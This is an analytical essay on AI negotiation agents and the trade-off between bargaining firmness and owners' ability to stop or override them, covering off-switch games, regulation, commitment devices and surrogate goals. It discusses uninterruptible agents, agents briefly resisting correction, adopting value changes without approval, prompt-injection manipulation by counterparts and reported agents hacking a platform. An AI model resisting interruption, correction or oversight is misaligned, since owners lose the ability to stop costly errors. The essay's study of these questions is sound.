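Giving up control is worthwhile when an owner expects to gain more from better terms than she loses from mistakes she could otherwise have stopped. Suppose a deal creates a surplus of 100, and a steerable agent gets her 50 of it. An uninterruptible agent gets her 80 when it reaches a deal, but 20% of its negotiations break down, so it averages 64 per negotiation, 14 more than the steerable agent.

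Now suppose the agent sometimes makes an error that costs her 1,000, and that she would have stopped in time if she could interrupt the agent. If this happens in 1.4% of negotiations, she loses an average of 14 per negotiation, which cancels the gain.

More generally, let *s* be what the uninterruptible agent gets when it reaches a deal, *b* the chance of breakdown, *e* the chance of an error that she would have stopped, and *L* the cost of that error. She should give up control only if (1 − *b*)*s* − *eL* is more than 50. The numbers are illustrative, but varying them one at a time shows which matter most:

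| Change to the example | Gain before errors | Error rate that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 1.4% |
| 10% of negotiations break down | 22 | 2.2% |
| 30% of negotiations break down | 6 | 0.6% |
| The agent gets 70 instead of 80 | 6 | 0.6% |
| She would have caught only half the errors | 14 | 2.8% |
| An error costs 200 | 14 | 7% |
| An error costs 10,000 | 14 | 0.14% |

If 37.5% of negotiations break down, the owner gains nothing even from an agent that never errs. The cost of an error matters more than anything else in the table because it has no upper limit. A bad contract can cost many times what a good one is worth, while tougher bargaining can add at most 50 here, since the steerable agent already gets half the surplus. An owner who can limit her agent's losses, for example by giving it a small budget, can therefore tolerate far more errors.

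She also has to know the error rate, and low rates are hard to measure. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1.4%, she would need to see about 213 negotiations in a row without an error. If an error costs 10,000, she would need to see more than 2,100.

### What a stop button is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out the value of a stop button in a setting without bargaining. The robot's goal is to benefit a human, but it is unsure whether a particular action will do so. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, which gives the human a chance to stop it.

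Suppose an agent is about to sign a deal that has a 99% chance of being worth 50 to its owner and a 1% chance of costing her 1,000. Signing at once is worth 39.5 on average. If the agent waits for her approval and she always judges correctly, she blocks the bad deals and averages 49.5. Her power to stop the agent is therefore worth 10, the average loss it prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human is never worse than acting alone, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either well or badly.

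People also press the button when they shouldn't. In this example, the button stops being worth having if the owner blocks more than about 20% of the good deals, or more than about 10% if she also fails to block half the bad ones. The paper's illustration is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot dealing with a fallible human will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

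The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a woman asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code was written for. All the combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these results for both of them:

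| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human's best policy is to refuse when she has the old version and agree when she has the new one, which is worth 1 on average. They do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs old-version code without asking, because the worst result is only −1, and asks about new-version code, which could crash her computer. So even a perfectly rational human can gain by letting an AI act alone some of the time. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, telling her exactly which version she has means the assistant should ask less often, not more.

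If the assistant can report everything it has seen, always asking is again as good as any other plan. A stop button is therefore most useful to an owner whose agent keeps her fully informed. In bargaining, though, being fully informed can hurt her. Gerratana and Koçkesen's owner held firm only because she didn't know what the counterpart had offered.

Both off-switch models assume that the human and the AI want the same result, that asking carries no penalty, and that they interact only once. Neither includes a bargaining opponent. The operating system behaves the same whether or not someone can press stop, but a counterpart may offer less if he expects the owner to step in. With an error rate of 1%, the owner's power to step in saves her 10 per negotiation in errors but costs her 14 in worse terms, so she would be 4 better off without it.

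### What the owner might need to stop

The mistake may be in the owner's instructions. She might enter the price per box where the agent expects the price per item, or forget to mention that she already owns a snowboard. Testing before launch catches many such mistakes. A stop button helps with the rest only if she notices the mistake and presses the button before the agent signs, which can happen within seconds.

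Testing helps less when circumstances change, because the instructions were right when the principal gave them. A manufacturer may send an agent to buy parts and then lose the customer who needed them. This risk grows with the length of the talks, so giving up control for an hour is much less risky than giving it up for a month. If there is a 0.5% chance each day of a change that makes the deal a costly mistake, the total risk is about 1.5% after three days.

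The risk of manipulation by the counterpart, such as the hidden instructions in Liu's tests, is harder to estimate, because the counterpart decides how hard to try. An owner who sees such an attempt can withdraw a steerable agent, but not an uninterruptible one. The counterpart can then keep trying, so an error rate measured on steerable agents will probably be too low for uninterruptible ones. A price cap enforced outside the model would protect the price, but the counterpart could still manipulate the agent into accepting a worse delivery date or warranty.

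The same fault can also affect many agents at once. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 negotiations with copies of one uninterruptible agent. If errors are independent and occur 1.4% of the time, the firm can expect about 14 errors costing 14,000 in total, roughly what it gains from better terms. If one shared fault causes all the errors, the firm instead has a 1.4% chance of losing 1,000,000. The average loss is the same, but losing 1,000,000 at once could bankrupt the firm.

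A stop button is especially valuable when agents share a fault, because an owner who notices the first error too late to save that deal can still halt the other agents. She could get much of the same protection without a button by launching the agents in small batches and checking the results before she launches more.

### When other people bear the losses

An owner will give up control too readily if part of the damage falls on someone else. Suppose each error by a hospital's purchasing agent does 1,000 of harm, of which 700 falls on patients who have to wait for a drug. The hospital bears only 300, so the gain of 14 per negotiation outweighs its expected losses until errors occur in 4.7% of negotiations. If the error rate is between 1.4% and 4.7%, the hospital benefits from using the agent even though the total expected harm exceeds the hospital's gain. A small company that would go bankrupt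 after losing 300 has the same incentive, because its creditors or customers would bear the rest.

The counterpart also loses, even if the agent never makes an error. He used to get 50, and now he gets 20 in the 80% of negotiations that succeed, or 16 on average. The owner gains 14 while the counterpart loses 34, so their combined total falls from 100 to 80.

Making owners pay for all the harm their agents' errors cause would address the risk to the hospital's patients, but it wouldn't protect the counterpart, because driving a hard bargain is generally legal.

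### Will competition favour agents that nobody can stop?

If uninterruptible agents average 64 and steerable ones 50, firms that give up control can charge customers less, and rivals may have to give it up too. Gabriel and colleagues expected such an arms race between AI assistants.

Competition can favour these agents even when they are a bad choice. Suppose giving up control gains an owner 14 per negotiation, but errors costing 1,000 occur in 2% of negotiations, so the owner loses 6 each time on average. After 50 negotiations, 36% of the owners who gave up control will have had no errors and will be 700 ahead. Other firms may copy these owners without noticing the ones who did worse.

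The bargaining advantage of uninterruptible agents shrinks as more firms adopt them, because two such agents may have no price that both will accept. Some counterparts will also refuse to deal with them. Many people dislike giving up control, even to software that bargains better than they do.

The best evidence for that last point comes from Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*. They recruited 324 people online, and their results cover the 243 whose groups finished the experiment. Players traded coloured chips in groups of three, and the chips were worth different amounts to each player. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. Each group played three games, in random order, with a different AI tool available in each:

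- The Advisor recommended a move, which the player could change or ignore.
- The Coach commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
- The Delegate made the move itself, and the player could read its reasons but couldn't veto or change what it did.

All three tools ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players decided on each turn whether to use the tool. When asked afterwards which they would choose for another game, 44% of players picked the Advisor, 19% the Delegate and 15% the Coach, while 21% wanted none. One player who chose the Advisor wrote, "I also like that I still have full control."

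The groups nevertheless gained the most from trade when they had the Delegate. In an earlier study, groups without AI achieved 53.7% of the largest possible gain. Access to the Delegate raised this by an estimated 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the Coach and 0.6 for the Advisor. Zhu and colleagues think people wasted much of the other tools' good advice. Players changed 29% of the offers they had asked the Advisor to write, and these changes made the trade smaller more often than larger. After receiving the Coach's advice, they revised only 31% of their own offers.

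The Delegate's advantage is uncertain. The probability of seeing a difference that large by chance was 3.3%, or 10% after correcting for testing three tools. Luck may also have inflated the estimate for these groups, since it is about 62%, above the 59.5% that all-AI groups reached in simulations. Time pressure may have contributed to the advantage too, because players had 60 seconds for each turn and the model used about ten of them, which left less time to consider its advice.

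The experiment shows that many people will forgo a better-performing tool to keep control, at least when little money is at stake and nobody has told them how well the tool performs. It does not test commitment, since players didn't know when others were using AI and so couldn't have given way because an agent was beyond its owner's control. Players also gave up control for only one turn at a time. The Delegate did well by proposing larger trades that benefited both sides. Players in the Delegate games who never used it for their own offers did slightly better than those who did, although they may have been better traders.

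A preference for control will slow the spread of uninterruptible agents most where people choose their own agents. A firm that cares only about profit may override its employees' preferences, but employees have their own reasons to resist. As Zhu and colleagues point out, a manager who delegates an important negotiation risks being blamed for an error that nobody checked for. Managers may therefore keep more control than is best for the firm, though the firm may still keep less than is best for everyone else.

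Large companies are also publicly asking for more control. Microsoft (2026) announced in November that it was working with more than 40 organisations, including Mastercard and Volvo Cars, on common standards for making AI agents more transparent and secure. It said that firms often can't reconstruct what happened between a request to a model and the result. This is weak evidence about what firms will do, since Microsoft sells security tools and joining an initiative requires little of a firm. A firm might still give up better visibility if that got it better prices.

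### Rules that require a way to stop

Owners might not be free to make some of these choices. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them during use. Where appropriate, those people must be able to halt the system with a stop button or something similar, and to disregard, override or reverse its output.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed the rules on high-risk systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The first group includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

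Buying houses or machine parts is not on that list, so Article 14 will not apply to most bargaining agents. It might cover an agent that settles employees' pay, because the employment category includes systems that make decisions affecting the terms of people's work. The employer would then need a way to override the agent's refusal of a pay claim, and employees who knew this would have a reason to hold out.

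Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, is broader in that it applies to every use of a model, but it covers only models that Microsoft develops. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), these models must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down, and must not keep working after their authorisation expires. Neither the businesses that deploy the models nor their users can remove these requirements. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* adds that a model should fail its task if completing it would break a rule.

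Microsoft has not yet trained any models on its draft code of conduct for keeping AI under human control, but expects a revised version to guide development from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the issue had become urgent after about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July (*Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, The Indian Express).

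Under such a code, an owner couldn't bind herself by telling the model to ignore later orders to stop or, if "correct" includes changing a price limit, to ignore a new limit. But the code only governs how a model responds when somebody tries to intervene. She could still bind herself by destroying her password, which would leave her unable to intervene, or by setting a price cap outside the model, which would hold however obedient the model is. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft asked for comments on how the code should deal with systems of several agents, so the final version could address this.

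### If everyone has to keep control

A duty that applied to everyone could leave owners better off, even though each would like an exemption. Return to the surplus of 100, ignore errors, and suppose that two uninterruptible agents never reach a deal because both insist on 80. An owner's average result then depends on both sides' choices:

| | Counterpart keeps control | Counterpart gives it up |
|---|---|---|
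| Owner keeps control | 50 | 16 |
| Owner gives it up | 64 | 0 |

If owners meet at random and no rule requires them to keep control, an owner gains by giving it up until 47% have done so. At that point everyone averages 34. If a rule made all of them keep control, everyone would average 50. The risk of errors also deters some owners from giving up control. With errors costing 1,000 in 1% of negotiations, only 13% would do so, and the average would be about 45.

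A rule requiring owners to keep a stop button that only ends the talks would prevent costly errors but leave the bargaining advantage intact. To remove the advantage, the rule would also have to require owners to keep the power to change the agent's limit or take over the talks, and prevent them from waiving that power.

When only some owners follow a rule to keep control of their agents, they earn less than those who don't, though they may still earn more than they would without the rule. If 80% keep control and 20% don't, those who comply average 43 and the others 51. Both groups would average 34 without the rule, but a manager who sees only that competitors are earning more may conclude that compliance was a mistake.

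The result is worse if the rule covers only one side of a market. Suppose every buyer has to keep control but sellers don't have to. Each seller can then give up control without the risk of meeting a buyer who has done the same, so sellers average 64 and buyers 16. The buyers would have done better with no rule. The AI Act reduces this danger for the systems it covers, because it applies to developers based outside the EU who sell there (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A voluntary code like Microsoft's can't do the same, since an owner who wants an uninterruptible agent can build one on another company's model.

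Buyers in that position could refuse to negotiate unless the seller's agent also remains under its owner's control. A buyer with several possible suppliers can insist on this, but one who depends on a single supplier may have to accept the 16.

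## Can an agent be firm in bargaining and still be stopped?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory and AI safety, put this question to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Many people hope that AI systems will cooperate better than humans do, because the systems can inspect one another. But if humans keep ultimate control of an AI, they can override any promise it makes. Dai thought that other AIs could then never trust it more than they trust the humans who control it.

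Christiano replied that this combines two separate problems, how to delegate effectively to an AI and how to make binding commitments. If a person has any way to make binding commitments, he can make them first and then delegate to an AI that he still controls.

Dai is right if the limit exists only in the agent's instructions, because whoever can rewrite the instructions can remove the limit, but Christiano is right if it exists somewhere else. Suppose Schelling's house buyer keeps $16,000 for the purchase and locks the rest of his money away until the sale is over. He can stop his agent, replace it or negotiate in person, but he can't pay $17,000 unless somebody lends him the difference. One reply to Dai suggested a similar arrangement, in which a simple "box" that nobody can override holds the resources while the AI itself stays open to correction.

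This separation is valuable when agents make mistakes. In an earlier example, an owner gained 14 per negotiation from a firm agent but lost 10 to errors she could no longer stop. If the firmness came from a locked account instead, she could keep the 14 and still stop the errors. The limit could still be set wrong, for example as a cap below what any seller would accept, but she would then lose a deal rather than be committed to a ruinous one.

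But a locked account can enforce only simple rules. If the buyer wants to bind himself to pay more than $16,000 only for a house with a sound roof, somebody has to judge the roof. In complicated agreements, another AI, sometimes called a treaty AI, might do the judging, but neither side could trust it if the other could override it. Christiano imagined making this AI answerable to a judiciary. The judiciary could be too slow and expensive to enforce the agreement itself, as long as it could correct the AI that did. He accepted that this leaves open how to build a judiciary that both sides trust. Two firms can often use an existing court or arbitrator, but two rival governments may have none.

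### Limiting what an override can do

Another approach is to keep an override but restrict it, so that the owner can correct mistakes without being able to concede.

One suggestion is to allow an override only when every party consents. This suits an agreement that the parties have already signed, since neither can escape it alone. But it doesn't hold a buyer to a price limit. If the seller is holding out for $17,000 and the buyer wants to give in, both will consent to lifting the buyer's limit. The rule also fails when an owner most needs to override her agent. If the agent sells her $20,000 house for $20, the buyer has no reason to let her cancel.

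A neutral body that can stop the agent, but can't raise its limit or accept an offer, is more promising. As with an owner's stop button, a stop ends the talks and gives the counterpart nothing, so he doesn't benefit from provoking one. The body would also have to prevent the owner from reopening the talks. Otherwise she could get her agent stopped by reporting a fault that didn't exist, and then concede in person. A long waiting period after each stop would remove this temptation, though it would also penalise owners whose agents had malfunctioned.

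The body would need to act faster than Christiano's judiciary, because an agent can sign a bad contract within seconds. If it can't, it could be allowed to cancel deals for a day after signing. An owner couldn't use cancellation to pay more, but she might ask the body to cancel a deal she regretted, so it would have to ask for evidence of an error.

An owner could instead pay to get out of a deal. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) proposes contracts for software agents that either side can leave by paying the other a penalty fixed in advance. A firm that has a machine break down, or that receives a much better offer, can leave without anyone having to prove what happened. The paper shows that these contracts can raise both sides' expected gains more than a contract that nobody can leave would, and can make some additional deals possible.

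People will sometimes stay in such a contract when they should leave. Suppose an owner has another offer worth 10 more to her than her current contract, and the penalty for leaving is 6. If she leaves, she gains 4. But if the other side leaves, she can take the offer and collect the penalty, which gains her 16. So if she has to decide before the other side does, she will stay whenever she thinks the chance that they will leave is above 25%. When both sides stay, hoping to collect the penalty, they can remain stuck in a contract that neither wants.

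It makes sense to pay the penalty for leaving a deal to the counterpart, who loses when the other party leaves, but not the penalty for abandoning a price limit, because the counterpart gains from that. If a buyer owed the seller $4,000 for exceeding a $16,000 limit, the seller would waive the money in return for a price of $17,000. The penalty for exceeding a limit therefore has to go to somebody else, who must also be hard to buy off.

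The penalty doesn't need to make conceding impossible. In *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo 1996), each side can revoke its position at a cost, and its share of the surplus rises with the cost of each further step back. In the earlier example from Dutta, where both sides lose 1 for every 1 they concede, neither can get more than two thirds of the surplus. If one side's loss rises to 3 for every 1 conceded, and the two are equally patient and always agree at once, that side's share must lie between 60% and 80%. An owner could therefore arrange to stop the agent for free and pay a steep penalty only for raising its limit. She could still concede if refusing would cause her a large loss, and the counterpart would know that small concessions were not worth the penalty to her.

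A mandate that expires gives the owner her control back after a set time. She can then use it to concede if a deal is still possible. Suppose the house buyer can't raise his $16,000 limit until Friday, and the seller expects to get $18,000 once he can. The seller gains $4,000 by selling today and $6,000 by waiting, so she will wait unless she thinks the chance of losing the sale in the meantime is more than one in three. If the buyer's authority to buy the house also ends on Friday, she gains nothing by waiting.

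The person who suggested the simple box to Dai also proposed letting an AI resist correction, but only for the moment it takes to complete an action such as a purchase. This would prevent an owner from cancelling a payment halfway through, but it would not pressure a counterpart to concede if they can wait a few seconds.

### Commitments that depend on the other side's

The commitments so far have been rigid, in that the limit stays the same whatever the other side has done. A conditional commitment is one whose content depends on what the other side has committed to. Game theorists usually explain it with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In this version, each cell gives player A's payoff first:

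| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| A defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get −2, when they could both have got −1 by cooperating. An unconditional promise to cooperate doesn't help, because the other player would still defect.

*Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considered players who submit computer programs that can read each other's code. *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) describes Tennenholtz's solution as a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both get −1. Neither has a reason to switch, because a player who submits anything else will face a program that defects and so can't get more than −2.

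The same idea could keep two rigid price limits from blocking a sale. Suppose the house seller's program asks for at least $19,000 and the buyer's offers at most $13,000. Both programs also have a clause to trade at $16,000 if the limits clash and the other program has the same clause. The seller and the buyer then each gain $4,000 instead of losing the sale. Each program still holds to its limit against a program without the clause.

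But the programs don't determine which price belongs in the clause. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. In the house sale, that includes every price from $12,000 to $20,000. If the seller writes $18,000 into her clause and the buyer writes $14,000 into his, the clauses don't match and the two sides clash again.

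A conditional program can also exploit agents that are willing to concede. DiGiovanni describes a program that demands everything if it can prove that the other program would eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. Two copies of this program can split the surplus evenly, but an agent that would rather concede than lose a deal gets nothing. Letting others read an agent's code is therefore risky for the owner of an agent that would concede.

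Requiring an exact copy is impractical for firms that write their own software, since two programs with the same policy would fail to cooperate if one had an extra comment in its code. Each agent could instead work out what the other's program will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can predict and classify such programs, and had the models write programs to play against one another. Some of the strategies that emerged were cooperative, others simply maximised the player's payoff, and some were deceptive, so access to another agent's code is useful only to the extent that the reader can understand it.

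Conditional commitments still require the owner to give up some control. Tennenholtz's solution would fail if a player could replace its program after the other player had read it. But an owner can include a stop button in the published program, along with a rule that stopping the agent ends the talks for a month. The counterpart could then see that the owner can stop the agent and that stopping it won't get him a better price.

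### Agents that learn when to commit

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) studies whether self-interested agents can learn to use conditional commitments. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself. After seeing all the proposals, each agent decides whether to commit to the joint plan. If all of them commit, the system makes them carry it out. Otherwise, they all act freely.

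The agents learned by trial and error, and each took into account how its proposals affected the others' willingness to commit. In the prisoner's dilemma above, they learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation almost every time. When no joint commitment was in force, they almost always defected. They also learned to reject plans in which they would cooperate and the other agent would defect, so an agent that always proposed defection couldn't exploit them.

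In a harder game, no agreement covering a single round could benefit both players. If both chose the same action they got nothing, and if they chose differently one gained 2 and the other lost 1. When the researchers let agents commit to several rounds at once instead of only one, the agents learned to take turns losing, which gave each a net gain of 1 every two rounds.

In another game, players could contribute to a common pool whose value grew by half before they shared it. The agents agreed to joint plans more than 99% of the time in groups of 2, 3, 5 and 10. During training, this version of the method also penalised agents for proposing plans that would leave anyone worse off than if they all acted independently.

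The researchers' method did better in the two-player games than the three others they tested. Those were agents trained independently, agents that could offer each other payments, and agents advised by a mediator that aimed for the best total result. In the prisoner's dilemma, the independent agents and those using payments ended up defecting, although the payment method might have done better with rules designed for that game.

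These commitments leave an owner a good deal of control. She could stop her agent at any time before it accepted a plan, and would lose control only for the rounds the plan covered. But she couldn't use them to issue an ultimatum, because any agent can refuse a plan, and then none of them is bound. The games also had an obvious fair solution, such as taking turns, so they don't show whether agents could agree when each preferred a different deal, which is the central difficulty in a house sale.

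### Making a clash less costly

If two sides can't agree on what is fair, they may still agree to make failure less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off, however they would have bargained without it. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two AIs that agree to simulate a war if their talks fail, and to honour the result instead of fighting a real one.

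Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, work through an example based on chicken. Before playing, the two drivers agree to choose "dare" or "swerve" on paper, as tokens, and to let the tokens determine what they actually do. The payoffs change as follows:

| Choices | Original game | With tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
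| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The improvement comes from the second driver's option to concede completely, which gives the first driver 8 and her nothing. She would never choose this on her own, but if his token is "dare" and hers is "swerve", she concedes and he pays her 3, leaving him with 5 and her with 3. If both tokens are "dare", they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve, for an average of −2 each.

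The remaining chance of a crash is deliberate, because without it daring would be safer and both drivers might do it more. With tokens, every payoff is half the original plus 2.5, so each driver has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that people play two games with the same structure in the same way. If so, both drivers should welcome the tokens even if each is convinced that the other was going to swerve.

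Similar agreements are possible in many other games. The drivers could also sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the tokens. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that such contracts make a safe improvement possible in nearly every game where one side's gain isn't always the other's loss. In tests on randomly generated games, allowing payments made safe improvements much more common and much more valuable. But real negotiations aren't random games, and all of these agreements require the players to bind themselves jointly before the game starts.

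*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes the most natural version for bargaining agents, which it calls renegotiation. Each program first makes the demand it would have made anyway. If the demands clash, the programs switch to an outcome that is better for both, provided both allow it. DiGiovanni describes a version that leaves neither side worse off than if it had conceded fully. If the house seller insists on $19,000 and the buyer on $16,000, they would trade at a price between the two. The buyer would gain at least $1,000 and the seller at least $4,000, instead of both getting nothing.

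The main objection is that people will bargain harder if they know they will lose less from a clash. Suppose the programs settle clashes at the midpoint between the two limits. The seller then gets an extra 50 cents for every dollar she adds to her demand, and the buyer has the same incentive to lower his offer. A counterpart whose program has no clause for settling clashes will face a tougher agent than before.

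DiGiovanni argues that an agent should offer the better outcome only to a counterpart that hasn't raised its demands because of the offer. One test is whether the counterpart would have demanded the same if the agent had refused to take part. Another is whether it would have demanded the same if it had known about that refusal before setting its demands. A counterpart that demands 60% whether or not the agent refuses, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known about the refusal in advance, passes the first test and fails the second. DiGiovanni considers it unsettled which test is needed.

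Either test requires each side to check what the other would have done in circumstances that never arose. This may be possible when the other side is a short program, but it is very hard when the other side is a firm whose managers chose the limit in a meeting. Even if nobody means to exploit the clause, a firm that keeps whichever agents earn the most will gradually end up with greedier ones.

### Giving an agent something harmless to protect

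A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement designed for threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who wants Bob to leave a local market and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. She can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob's business is unharmed.

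Bob may still have to leave the market. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* says the technique addresses only the harm from threats that are carried out, and doesn't prevent people from losing resources to extortion.

Surrogate goals are harder to combine with human control than a price limit is. Once Alice threatens to burn her money, Bob has every reason to keep the agent from giving in, since he doesn't care whether she burns it. Even if he can't change the agent's instructions, he only has to be able to stop it before it gives in. Alice then gets nothing, and the worst she can do is burn $100. If she expects this, she will go back to threatening him with advertisements. A stop button would therefore defeat a surrogate goal, even though it is harmless when the agent is holding out for a good price.

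Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can adopt such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and compared how often a model gave in to each. Just explaining the idea in the prompt worked poorly. Training the model on examples in which it treated both threats alike worked much better. So did using three separate prompts to detect a threat to burn money, translate it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and respond to the translation. With this method, the model that wrote the final response had no information that the real threat was harmless.

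The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects. The researchers collected 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, to check that the models wouldn't protect the money there too. By a rough conversion of their results, the method changed the models' choices by 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models and more than 10% for simple prompting without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers used older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so current ones may need less help. They did not test whether an opponent would switch to the harmless threat.

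An opponent might have private reasons not to switch threats. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that neither side may know exactly how attractive each threat is to the other. For example, if the advertisements would also bring Alice new customers, burning the same amount of money would leave her worse off than running them, and Bob might not know this.

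The objection about harder bargaining applies here too. Once refusing does Bob little harm, he may prefer agents that refuse more often. Alice would then burn her money more often without gaining anything, leaving her worse off than if he had never adopted the goal.

Rules meant to keep AI systems under control could prevent them from adopting surrogate goals. DiGiovanni considers a developer that forbids its AI to change its values without human approval. If a conflict cut the AI off from all humans, it could not adopt a surrogate goal when one would be most useful. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult anyone. Many developers would be reluctant to allow this, because the AI would have to decide whether the exception applied. A firm can avoid the problem by giving its agent the surrogate goal before bargaining starts.

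### A delay before commitments bind

The "boomerang" protocol deals with clashes by giving people time to take a commitment back. The name comes from a version of the game of chicken in which a driver throws the steering wheel out of the window and it flies back once. The driver can then catch it or let it go for good.

Both sides publish their commitments on a shared system that records the time of each. Either side can withdraw until a fixed period has passed, when the commitments become binding. Before the period ends, each side submits a sealed final decision, which it reveals afterwards. Only the side that committed later can make its decision depend on the other's.

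Suppose the period is one day. The house seller commits to a minimum of $19,000 at 9:00, and the buyer commits to a maximum of $16,000 at 9:01, before seeing her message. The buyer can submit a decision to withdraw his limit if she keeps hers. She keeps hers, so he withdraws his and buys the house for $19,000. He gains only $1,000, but without that day both would have lost the sale. Either could also have used the day to correct a mistyped limit.

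An additional rule lets the sides improve on a hasty result. The earlier side can make its decision depend on a new offer from the later side. For example, if the seller wanted a quick sale, the buyer could offer to complete it that week for $18,500. The seller could then withdraw her original limit on the condition that he did so.

The protocol doesn't end the race to commit. The seller got her price because she published a minute earlier, so owners still have a reason to publish first. The protocol's author accepts this and aims only to keep speed from mattering after the beginning. The author also concedes that the delay can start a new race to submit the sealed decision. Somebody who submits it immediately has probably decided not to withdraw, so an early submission puts pressure on the other side even though nobody can read it. To prevent this, the author proposes refusing sealed decisions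 until part of the period has passed.

Owners might find other ways to reveal their decisions early. To discourage this, the protocol lets anyone who learns a sealed decision before the deadline cancel the commitment, so telling the counterpart would be self-defeating. But an owner could announce her decision publicly and pay a trusted intermediary to seal and submit it for her. If the intermediary kept the sealed version secret, nobody could prove that they knew its contents, and the announcement would be believable. The author lists this as an unsolved problem.

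The author expects the hardest part to be getting people to use the system. It helps only if committing outside it is harder or less convincing, and an owner can bind herself immediately by locking up her money or destroying her password.
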